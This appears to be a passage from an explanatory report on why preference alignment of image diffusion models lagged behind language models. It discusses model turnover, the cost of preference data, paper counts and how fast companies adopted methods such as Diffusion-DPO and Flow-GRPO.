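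Image models replaced each other quickly, which may have added to the delay. Stable Diffusion was first released in August 2022, and Stability AI followed it with version 2.0 in November and Stable Diffusion XL the next July. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* points out that preference data collected for one base model may no longer work well for the next, so each change can require collecting new data. A company that expects to replace its model within months has less reason to pay for thousands of judgements of its pictures. OpenAI, by contrast, kept building on GPT-3 for nearly two years.

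This explanation has limits. *Free Lunch Alignment* proposes a method that needs no preference pairs, which gave its researchers a reason to stress the cost of collecting them. ByteDance dealt with the problem by having annotators judge pictures from several models and versions, so that the reward models would carry over better. It also released Seedream 3.0 only a month after describing Seedream 2.0, and both had a preference stage.

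### Research attention

Academic research on aligning diffusion models also trails the work on language models, but the gap is smaller than it first appears. In Liu and colleagues' counts of alignment papers from January 2026, the ratio is about 14 to one in favor of language models, mostly because there were 8.4 times as many papers on language models overall. Papers on language models were also 1.7 times as likely to concern alignment, but without that difference the ratio would still have been more than eight to one.

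Even the factor of 1.7 is uncertain, because it rests on Google Scholar searches and "alignment" doesn't mean the same thing in both fields. In papers on image models, the word often means prompt faithfulness, which could inflate their count. Other papers describe training on a preference score as reward fine-tuning and may not use the word "alignment". For language models, alignment also covers honesty, refusals of dangerous requests and other topics with few counterparts in image generation. Diffusion models also produce sound, video and molecules, so some of the counted papers aren't about image generators.

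The counts also date from nearly two years after Stable Diffusion 3, so they can't show whether a lack of research held companies back in 2022 and 2023 or whether researchers were waiting for companies to release models worth aligning. The dates of individual methods are mixed evidence. Stability AI adopted Diffusion-DPO within four months and Alibaba adopted Flow-GRPO within about three, which suggests that companies were ready to use a suitable method as soon as one appeared. But ReFL was available from the spring of 2023, and ByteDance described a similar method in a major generator nearly two years later.
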